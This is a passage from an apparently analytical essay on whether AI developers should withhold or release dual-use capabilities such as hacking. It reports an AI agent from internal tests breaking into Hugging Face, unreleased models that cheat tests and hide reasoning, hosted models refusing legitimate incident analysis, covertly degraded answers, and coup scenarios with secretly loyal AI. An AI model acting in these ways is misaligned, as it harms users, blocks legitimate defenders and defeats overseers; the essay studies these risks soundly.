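The gap between open and closed models may be larger than most of these figures. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though the data are admittedly imperfect. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less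 capable than the strongest closed American models.

The gap is narrower in a comparison with a model that OpenAI does withhold from the general public. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models break into simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, where the attacker had to pass from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 or $3, against $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

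How long someone waits for a capability depends on their access to hardware as well as on release dates. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after announcing the model, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. Few criminals or hospitals own that much hardware, though both could pay another company to run the model. Smaller models catch up later. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best performance available a year or less earlier.

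The lag could also change if developers withheld more. These measurements come largely from a period when the leading companies sold their best models to anyone with an account, so imitators could learn from the models' answers, which they can't do with a restricted model they have no access to. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

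Rivals sometimes hold back too. When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model on its cyber index. Z.ai's caution evidently gave defenders only weeks of extra time, but it suggests that foreign developers don't publish everything as soon as they can.

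### Delaying attackers and delaying defenders

The lag of open models is the same for everyone, whereas theft and distillation are open mainly to people with money and skill. Commey built a mathematical model to work out when this inequality matters. It begins with a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI system and must decide how to release it. Three groups of people might use the system:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can go after a substitute if the laboratory withholds the system.
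- Opportunistic adversaries have little skill or money, and mostly use whatever is easy to get.
- Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who would use the system for protection.

The laboratory can choose among four policies. Under controlled access, it lets people use the system only as a hosted service or by permission. With a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders the system immediately and releases the weights to the public later. With safeguarded open weights, it publishes the weights immediately but trains the system to refuse harmful requests. With minimally restricted open weights, it publishes the weights with few or no such safeguards.

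If the laboratory keeps control, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute, and nobody knows when they will find one. Commey treats each group's wait as random, with a chance of success that stays the same every month until it finds one. The yearly rate of success is λ_S for adversaries and λ_D for defenders, and the average wait in years is one divided by the rate. Commey starts with rates of 0.95 and 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. Commey chose these rates for illustration, since nobody has measured either one.

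Where a group has several independent routes to a capability, the rates add up. Suppose an adversary's yearly rate is 0.20 for theft, 0.25 for distillation and 0.50 for a rival's release, for a total of 0.95. If the laboratory then made theft impossible, the total would fall to 0.75 and the average wait would rise from 1.05 years to 1.33. That is a delay of only about three and a half months, because the other routes would still be open.

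Commey next adds up how long each group has the capability while the laboratory restricts it, giving later years less weight according to a discount rate ρ. For a group with rate λ, the total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). This total rises with λ because people who find a substitute sooner have it for longer. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With Commey's starting values and a discount rate of 0.35, the totals are 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, a difference of about two months.

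Commey calls the analytic results elementary, and this one is nearly a truism. It is useful mainly because people who say that withholding gains time rarely say for whom. It does not show that the laboratory should release the system. Release removes the adversaries' advantage over defenders by giving everybody the capability at once, including adversaries who would otherwise have waited a year and opportunists who might never have found a substitute.

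Suppose the capability, or a substitute for it, is worth one unit to anyone who has it at the end of one year. If the capability is withheld, a group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year will have one by then with probability 1 − e^(−λ). Release makes the group certain to have the capability, so it adds e^(−λ) units on average.

| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds |
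|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries (λ_S = 0.95) | 61% | 0.39 units |
| Defenders (λ_D = 0.70) | 50% | 0.50 units |
| Opportunistic adversaries (λ close to 0) | Close to 0% | Nearly 1 unit |

Release gives defenders more than it gives sophisticated adversaries, but it gives opportunists the most. Whether it makes people safer depends on how much harm each group does or prevents with a unit. Suppose that sophisticated adversaries do as much harm with a unit as defenders prevent with one, and that opportunists, being less competent, do a tenth as much. Release then adds 0.49 units of harm and prevents 0.50, which is about equal. If opportunists do a fifth as much, release adds 0.59 units of harm, and the laboratory should withhold. Neither calculation includes the harm from being unable to take the weights back.

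At other rates, release helps adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries are slow to find substitutes (λ_S = 0.2) and defenders are quick (λ_D = 1.5), release adds 0.82 units to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders. Adversaries can also gain more when they are quicker than defenders (λ_S = 2, λ_D = 0.5), if the capability is useful enough to them. If they get five times as much out of it as defenders do, release adds 0.68 units to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders.

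Commey also shows that the case for release always gets stronger when adversaries find substitutes faster, because restriction then prevents less harm. Suppose that sophisticated adversaries with the capability would do 100 units of harm in the long run, and that release would be worse than control by 75 units if they had no substitutes. Release then becomes the better policy once λ_S / (λ_S + ρ) exceeds 0.75. At a discount rate ρ of 0.35, that happens when adversaries can expect a substitute within about eleven months. But if release would be worse by 120 units, control remains the better policy even if every sophisticated adversary already has the capability, because the harm from opportunists and the irreversibility of release still outweigh the benefits.

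Withholding a system from defenders does not disarm a hostile state that already has an equivalent. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download, faced a similar problem after an AI agent from OpenAI's internal tests broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial hosted models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The refusals delayed only the defender, and the delay was short because the staff could finish the job with GLM-5.2, an open model they ran on their own computers. Commey notes that nobody knows how often such refusals delay legitimate work.

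The example also shows a weakness in Commey's model, which assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. That assumption suits theft and resale, but a rival's open release reaches adversaries, defenders and opportunists on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out shared events of this kind. If a comparable open model arrives within four to seven months, the laboratory's own release will have added very little after a year for any group that can run the open model, and the laboratory's decision matters mainly before that model arrives. The starting values are therefore more plausible for a capability that open developers can't match, or choose not to publish, than for hacking.

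### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window gives selected defenders the system early, but they are protected only when they have put it to use. Commey calls the rate at which they do this μ, so a typical deployment takes 1/μ years on average. The head start is worth something only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release, which comes after τ years. The chance of that is

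μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the window never closed. The rest of the formula is the chance that one side or the other finishes before it closes. The left column of the table uses Commey's starting values, and the right column uses an unfavourable case that Commey describes. The middle column keeps the starting value for defenders but assumes that adversaries wait four months on average, which is Epoch AI's figure for the lag of open models.

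| Length of the window | Defenders need 5 months, adversaries 13 (μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95) | Defenders need 5 months, adversaries 4 (μ = 2.5, λ_S = 3) | Defenders need 2 years, adversaries 3 months (μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 34% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 43% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 45% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 45% | 11% |

Lengthening the window soon adds little. In the left column, going from one year to no limit adds two percentage points, whereas halving the time defenders need would raise the one-year figure from 70% to 84%. In the right column, a laboratory that announces a year of exclusive access for defenders has only a one-in-nine chance of protecting them in time.

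The middle column probably makes open releases look worse than they are. Commey assumes a random wait, in which a substitute is as likely to appear in the first month as in any other, but open models follow closed ones after a fairly regular interval. If adversaries always had to wait exactly four months, defenders who need five months on average would finish first 57% of the time, not 45%. All these figures are for a single typical deployment and leave out defenders who never receive the system, recipients who leak it and protections that turn out not to work.

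### What the simulation can show

To compare the four policies, Commey gave a value to every benefit and harm and computed the total for each policy. With the starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranked slightly ahead of immediate safeguarded release, with controlled access third and minimally restricted weights last. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as advice because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

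Commey then repeated the calculation for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to try, not the chances that each policy is right, and nobody knows which combinations resemble the real world. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% when Commey allowed the inputs to vary less, and rose to 32.3% when they varied more, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

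How the shares vary is more informative. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of the cases where sophisticated adversaries were slowest to find substitutes, and in 12.9% of those where they were fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more, with the share rising from 2.5% at the low end to 38.2% at the high end. The benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, also mattered more than the adversaries' speed. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of cases where those benefits were small and 6.5% where they were large. Proving that a foreign laboratory will soon have the same capability therefore settles only part of the question of whether to withhold it.

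The success of safeguarded open weights depends on the assumption that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though a skilled user can remove them. That starting value looks generous. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused its cyber tasks, but that asking again a few times was enough to get past the refusals. An opportunist can do that as easily as an expert. If most opportunists would, safeguarded weights offer little more protection than unrestricted ones.

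Commey's calculation handles catastrophes poorly. It includes a one-time loss because nobody can recall released weights, but at the starting values this loss is less than a third of the long-run harm from opportunistic misuse under minimally restricted release. A capability with which one person could kill a million people would need a loss far larger than any Commey tried, and a large enough loss makes controlled access better than immediate release however quickly adversaries find substitutes. But the loss should shrink if an equivalent open model already exists, because the laboratory's release would then add less danger. Commey holds the loss fixed even when substitutes arrive faster, which overstates the harm of release in those cases.

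### Using the delay to prepare

If withholding only delays people, its value depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. This is the central point of *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Toner accepts most of the button argument. She agrees that AI may make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that existing defences can't reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep such AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely, for example by tracking advanced chips and locking down weights.

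Toner's reason is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A policy aimed at the most advanced systems can concentrate on a few enormous computing centres, but one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, has to cover more and more people with cheaper and cheaper equipment. Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

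Controls on nuclear weapons have taken great effort even without that problem. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* mentions decades of diplomacy, international inspection and even military confrontation. These controls worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. The need for advanced chips is a similar obstacle for someone training the strongest models, but much less of one for someone who has downloaded an older model.

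Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For computer attacks, she suggests training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building new abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines that work against many germs. She offers these as illustrations, since she isn't a specialist in either field. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that societies should also reduce the harm a widespread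 capability would do.

Toner sees value in developers keeping new models private while open equivalents lag behind, and she favours limited efforts to lengthen the delay. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities so that preparations can start earlier. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. Their remaining disagreement is about what happens when the delay ends.

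Some harms may leave no time to adapt. A lag of four to seven months is longer than the median patching time in Verizon's study, but the organisations in that study fully fixed fewer than half of the flaws. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, another interviewee, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

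Adaptation faced a hard test in the autumn of 2026. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that became public in October, known as "Black October". The specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert thought this looked like the system working, since more people and resources were going into repairs, but he expected the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. Defenders still had to rush at the end despite months of warning, though the rush might have been worse without it.

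Preparing is harder in biology, where even the Covid vaccine took longer to arrive than any lag in the table of open models. No comparable measurement exists for open models' biological abilities, and AISI says its cyber results don't carry over to other fields. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the preparations too difficult, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much more dangerous. She wrote that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together.

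This reply shows that adaptation has limits, but it isn't enough to defend premise 4. If a substitute will appear in six months and no defence is possible, people will be exposed in six months whatever the first laboratory does. Suppose general access to the capability brings a 2% chance of disaster each year. Withholding it for those six months avoids about one percentage point of risk, a reduction well worth having when the disaster is a plague. But the 2% annual risk still begins when the substitute appears.

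Longer protection requires either restricting something else that attackers need, as DNA screening does, or having every developer that could supply the capability withhold it too. There are still few such developers. *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory could, which is one reason Alexander worries less about openness now than he did in 2015. An agreement among a few laboratories and their governments could therefore delay attackers much longer than one company can, but it would also leave very few organizations with the capability.

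## Whether withholding concentrates power

Someone who sensibly decides not to hand out the buttons to the public still has at least one, and perhaps a great many. The usual version of the thought experiment ends with that decision, and we know nothing about the person's character or plans.

Premise 5 of the button argument is that withholding a capability does less harm than it prevents. Withholding does harm by denying the public benefits such as better defences, and by leaving power with whoever keeps the capability. In 2015, Musk and Altman feared that concentration of power more than they feared the occasional bad user.

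That power has several parts, which don't always go together. Imagine a company whose model finds software flaws that no other model can find.

| What the company may have to itself | What it could do with it | How others could get a share without a public release |
|---|---|---|
| The capability | Repair the flaws, or break in through them | Several independent bodies use the model too |
| The decision on who gets access | Favour its friends and refuse its competitors | A board, court or regulator can overrule it |
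| The profit | Buy more computers, lobby politicians, take over rivals | Governments tax it, or anyone can buy shares |
| The knowledge of what the model can do | Act before anyone else sees a reason to prepare | Outsiders test the model and publish the results |

Withholding a capability concentrates it by definition, but doesn't necessarily concentrate the profit from it or information about the model. A government could tax away most of the profit and publish its own tests of the model while the public still had no access. Conversely, a company that sells hosted access to everybody shares the capability but keeps the profit and can close any customer's account.

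### Bostrom's longer answer

Bostrom was not indifferent to this danger, although the button remark makes him sound that way. In a 2016 technical report, he examined what would happen if AI developers released their source code and published their methods as soon as they could. He found both good and bad in such openness. The final version appeared in a journal the next year.

Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness would be desirable in the near term. One person's use of software doesn't leave less of it for others, so giving it away spreads the benefits at almost no cost. The medium term is harder to judge, because a company that can't profit from its ideas may spend less on research, though it may still have other reasons to invest. A mining company that invents a way to reach its own buried ore gains from the invention even if other mines copy it, and talented researchers prefer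 employers who let them publish. Bostrom couldn't tell whether requiring everyone to be open would speed up AI or slow it down. He thought a single developer choosing to be more open would probably speed it up, and that faster progress would be good on balance over the medium term.

For the long term, he distinguished two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people AI empowers use it for the common good.

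Openness makes the control problem harder by tightening the race to advanced AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them stay close to the leader. Suppose that a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could add it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival go first. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more developers near the front also raises the chance that one of them skips safeguards, just as having more users raises the chance of misuse. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten.

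Bostrom accepted part of Musk's argument about the political problem, agreeing that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he also described how openness could help a small group to win, by giving a "guy in a garage" a better chance of adding the last piece to what larger organisations have published. Suppose that building the AI takes three new ideas, and that a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each in the time available, and so a 0.1% chance of finding all three. Ten researchers working together have a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 28% chance of finding all three. If they work in secret, the team is therefore about 276 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If everyone publishes and only one idea is still missing, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to find it.

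The paper also contains an example much like the button. Bostrom supposes that biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a microorganism that could wreak havoc on the natural environment, while protection stays prohibitively expensive. In a world of many independent powers, he expects somebody to release it eventually, by accident, as blackmail, in a war or out of a wish for the apocalypse. His solution is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can solve global coordination problems. He adds that a singleton could express the wishes of many people, and that one could want a singleton without wanting a small group to capture the future. The distinction is real, but a small group that had captured the future would presumably also claim to express the wishes of many people.

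His verdict depends on whose interests count. He judged that a closer race was probably bad on balance if the main aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. He found it more plausible that a closer race would be good if the priority is people alive today, because it makes a wide distribution of the benefits more likely, and a small share of an enormous fortune is worth far more to a person than no share. The verdict also depends on what developers are open about. He favoured openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals almost without reservation, and thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but might also intensify the race.

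Bostrom noticed a flaw in the plan to share everything early and stop later, which Sutskever had described privately. The plan brings the early benefits of openness and avoids the dangerous race at the end, but it does little to prevent a monopoly, because a developer that can stop sharing at the critical moment hasn't committed itself to sharing advanced AI. OpenAI's later history fits this argument well.

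Bostrom's conclusions are much weaker than the claim that nobody should give everyone a powerful capability. He called them tentative, and they depend on the time period, what is being shared and the reader's moral views. They are also much more about science and source code than finished models, so they don't settle whether the public should have hosted access to a model that finds software flaws.

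### How a small group could take power

Coups have always needed many people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove the need for their cooperation, so that a very small group or even one person could seize a country, including an established democracy.

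They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, which would survive safety tests and pass from each generation of AI to the next because older systems help build newer ones. A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy.

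The most direct danger of withholding is exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to keep the most powerful capabilities from the public for safety reasons, and count this among the ways power will become concentrated. The restrictions would probably apply to most employees too, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, perhaps on the grounds that it saves time, and a head of state could demand it for national security. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own unreleased models, describes a similar scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get privileged access to their company's next system, and without adequate oversight some of them begin to use it for their own ends.

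Davidson and colleagues also expect fewer companies to remain at the frontier. The cost of developing a leading model was growing about 2.5 times a year when they wrote, so fewer organisations could afford to compete, even though, as Toner also observed, older models soon become cheap to match. Once AI can do AI research by itself, a short lead might become a very long one. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months of fully automated research would bring as much progress as three ordinary years. Open models now trail by four to seven months, which would then be an enormous gap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by influencing regulation while it is still ahead.

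In one invented story in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Dr Reeves runs a government project to build superintelligence. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, so he makes every new system secretly loyal to himself. Soon the army's drones and tanks are loyal to him too, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots. At first he wants to keep a dangerous capability from people who might misuse it, the motive that the button argument recommends.

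The scenario requires AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and either armed forces that rely on it or an overwhelming lead over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. As evidence that a small force might be enough, they cite past coups that succeeded with only a few battalions, but those plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. An AI company with an excellent hacking model and no soldiers would still have to keep the army from intervening.

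They strongly advise against letting only one person or body have any capability of this kind, but who else should have it depends on what it does. They would keep military capabilities from the public and have several government bodies oversee them. Hacking capabilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems, then more widely. Employees and outside auditors would share the ability to do AI research, so that nobody could give an AI system a secret loyalty that others couldn't detect. They would make political strategy capabilities public wherever possible.

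We can't infer much about how dangerous a capability is when one person has it from how dangerous it is when everyone does. Strategic advice on alliances, campaigns and legal loopholes could help a would-be autocrat enormously if nobody else had anything as good, but it is hard to see how a lone malcontent could use it to cause a catastrophe. The ability to design germs is very dangerous when many people have it, but it is less useful to a chief executive who wants to run the country than to someone who wants to destroy it.

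### Research behind closed doors

Power can also become concentrated without anyone plotting a coup. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects that a few private companies now decide who may work on the most advanced AI and which research is allowed. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and universities that made many of the original discoveries can't access the systems built on them.

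Konwinski's main example is a policy that Anthropic adopted and then withdrew in 2026. Under the policy, the company's AI could give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems, without telling them. He objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. He thinks many of the people who run these companies are thoughtful and serious, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". The case shows how easily a rule against misuse can become a rule against competition. A company that inspects its customers' requests for signs of an attack can also inspect them for signs of a competitor, and the customers cannot check which it is doing.

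Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe, since medicine, aviation and engineering improved because people could openly find one another's mistakes. Bostrom's 2017 paper makes a related point, that developers may deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which are easier to test, so outsiders could be especially useful for work on safety. Konwinski also credits the internet's success to people who kept its basic rules open to everyone, but this comparison is less convincing because rules for sending data between computers don't help anyone make a bioweapon.

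His proposal is more cautious than his complaint. He rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share powerful computers and access to the best models. This would let in thousands of researchers but not the general public, so someone who accepts the button argument could support it. He admits that such a commons would never have as much money as the largest companies.

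Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that concentration makes society fragile. If nonproliferation policies leave only a few suppliers, they wrote, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and an attacker who finds a weakness in one model can exploit it in every product built on it. They preferred resilience, meaning many overlapping defences that still work when some AI falls into the wrong hands. Davidson and colleagues have the same worry about a government that buys all its AI from one supplier. But this is an argument for variety more than for openness. Five closed companies with different models would provide some variety, while a thousand firms building on one open model would share its faults. Bostrom warned that open development might make AI systems more alike for that reason.

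### Models that never leave the company

By late 2026 some people inside the leading companies were discussing whether to stop releasing their best models. For the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

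These people mostly feared misbehaviour, describing models that cheat on their tests, hide their reasoning and are hard to contain. Keeping such a model from the public does little about those faults, and Mills points out that unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility also covers how it uses models itself. The spokesperson meant safety in general, but the statement applies just as much to misuse, because people at the company can still use an unreleased model.

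Internal use, whatever the reason for it, would concentrate knowledge of the capability as well as the capability itself. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The public learned of this because the company chose to show it. It learned of the employees' fears because some of them talked to a journalist, and several said they expected executives to put profit ahead of safety. The public can't depend on companies or their employees volunteering such information to find out what a company can do.

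Some people thought AI companies could solve this problem by keeping their strongest models internal and offering outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. Hospitals and engineers would then get part of the benefit. But the companies would still decide which problems to use those models on, and that power might eventually matter more than the revenue.

### One holder or many users

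The button arithmetic gives a way to compare the two dangers. Suppose a company that keeps a capability to itself has a 5% chance of abusing it, and each member of the public given access would have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. By the formula for many users, the chance that at least one member of the public abuses it reaches 5% at about 51,000 users. Beyond that number, abuse by the public is more likely than abuse by the company. A successful AI product has many times 51,000 users, so on these figures withholding looks much safer.

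Other guesses give very different results. The table shows how many users it takes for abuse by the public to become as likely as abuse by the company.

| Chance that the company abuses the capability | One member of the public in a million would | One in 100 million would | One in 10 billion would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 million | 101 million |
| 5% | 51,000 | 5.1 million | 513 million |
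| 20% | 223,000 | 22 million | 2.2 billion |
| 50% | 693,000 | 69 million | 6.9 billion |

The answers range from the population of a small town to most of humanity, and there is no good evidence for choosing among them. The company's 5% is as much a guess as the public's one in a million, because it has to account for whoever runs the company next, any government that takes it over and any thief who copies the model.

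The comparison also understates the risk of release, because a company that releases a capability still has it, and the public's chance of abuse adds to the company's own. If 10,000 users each have a one-in-a-million chance of abusing the capability, release adds about one percentage point. The overall chance of abuse then falls only if release also cuts the company's chance from 5% to below about 4%. With 51,000 users, release would have to cut the company's chance to zero.

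Releasing powerful AI capabilities widely might well reduce the risk of someone seizing power somewhat. Davidson and colleagues suggest that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, which is less likely when other people have the same tools. This is the best version of the argument Altman made to Levy. It requires only that one powerful company would behave better if it were not the only one, not that the collective force of humanity can contain every criminal.

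Several companies with the capability might restrain one another without any public release. If each of five companies had a 5% chance of trying to abuse it, the chance that at least one would try is 23%, but each would face four others with similar means. Those others would have to stop nearly four in five attempts to reduce the chance of a successful abuse to about 5%, the same as if only one company had the capability.

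The arithmetic so far treats every abuse as equally bad, which is its worst fault. If we compare expected harm instead, the break-even number rises from 50,000 users to five million if abuse by the company would do 100 times as much harm as abuse by one member of the public, and falls to 500 if the reverse is true. These ratios make sense only if we can measure a plague and a dictatorship on the same scale, and people who agree on every probability may still disagree about which is worse. A plague kills people who would have survived a coup, but the survivors can develop a vaccine and rebuild. The leaders of an AI-enabled coup could perhaps stay in power indefinitely, since they would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

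The calculation is most useful when applied to one capability at a time. With the ability to design germs, a member of the public could do vast harm, and a company gains little power from being the only one to have it, so even a small user base is too large. For political strategy, billions of people could be allowed access. For finding software flaws, misuse and concentrated power are both serious dangers but neither is overwhelming, which may be why people argue about that capability more than any other.

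### Sharing power without sharing the capability

Giving everyone the model does not give everyone the power while computing power is scarce, though supporters of open weights often assume it does. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom pointed out that once developers share their algorithms, they differ mainly in their access to computers and data. Computers cost money and governments can control them to some extent, so influence over AI would follow existing wealth and political power more closely. This is far from Musk's picture of AI as an extension of each person's will, but Bostrom thought some people might reasonably prefer it to control by whichever laboratory happened to make the crucial discovery.

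Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. A citizen running one copy on a rented machine couldn't counter that, but one copy may be all a criminal needs. Open weights therefore spread the ability to do harm more evenly than the ability to resist a powerful company. But they also limit the company's control, because it can't cut off a newspaper that runs its own copy or quietly give worse answers to a competitor that does the same.

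Ownership of AI companies is easier to spread. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposed that private companies keep developing artificial general intelligence (AI about as broadly capable as people) under government safety rules, but that investors worldwide be able to buy shares in them. Foreign governments could invest too, with each country limited to perhaps 20%. A rival state that owns part of a project has less reason to race against or sabotage it, and rich and influential shareholders have a reason to stop the host government from seizing it.

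Bostrom compares this with a project run by the American government. Even if all Americans owned it equally, it would leave out the other 95.8% of the world's population. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, he calculates 0.96 for the national project and guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small and both distributions are extremely unequal, although taxes on the companies' profits would spread the money further. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would plausibly have even less under the realistic alternatives.

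A company can share its profits widely while its founders keep control. Bostrom gives the example of three classes of shares with one, ten and a thousand votes each. If the founders owned 1% of the company in thousand-vote shares and everyone else owned one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He would like votes to be widely spread as well as profits, but he also lists the founders' loss of control among the reasons AI companies had for staying private, along with the duty to disclose information and the rules that protect whistleblowers. Disclosure and whistleblower protection are drawbacks for a company with secrets to keep, but they would help anyone who worries that only the company knows what its models can do. Mills mentions that Anthropic has since gone public.

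One version of the plan would concentrate capability further. The government would help a single company get far ahead by hindering its competitors or letting it buy them, which would leave more time for safety work. Bostrom takes no side between one company and several. In a preamble to a later version of the paper, he says he is not highly confident in the plan and wanted people to be able to compare it with the alternatives. The plan is a useful but partial answer to premise 5. It shows that a company can withhold a capability and still share the money, but it does much less to stop the company's leaders from abusing that capability.

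Somebody outside has to be able to see what the people with access to a withheld capability are doing, and to stop them. Davidson and colleagues propose that companies report what their models can do, and who is using them for what, to officials, independent auditors and legislators from all the major parties. Several people would have to approve the riskiest uses, and the company would keep logs that even its chief executive couldn't avoid. They accept that a powerful leader might remove many of these checks on the way to seizing power. Some checks, such as contract conditions that the other party can enforce, are harder to remove.

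Government oversight also raises the question of who would oversee the government. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the project to build the atomic bomb, and that Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn of it until after President Roosevelt's death. A state that took charge of AI to prevent its misuse could be as secretive, and it would be adding AI to the military power it already had.

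Even honest overseers may be unable to check a company if they lack the capability it withholds. Davidson and colleagues warn that auditors with weaker AI than the company's could fail to find a secret loyalty that its best model had helped to hide. A company that wants outsiders to be able to check it therefore has to let some of them use the capability it withholds from everyone else, not just read reports.

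## Ways of giving access to some and not to all

A developer has options between publishing a model's weights and letting nobody outside the company use it. It can release the model in stages, host it and control what people do with it, admit only users it has checked, or train it without the knowledge that would make it dangerous. In 2019, OpenAI used a staged release for a model that few people would now find alarming.

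### Releasing a model in stages

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published a small version but withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it to automate spam, false news and fake accounts. OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released two intermediate versions and then the full one. It could stop between stages, but it didn't choose who received each version and couldn't take one back.

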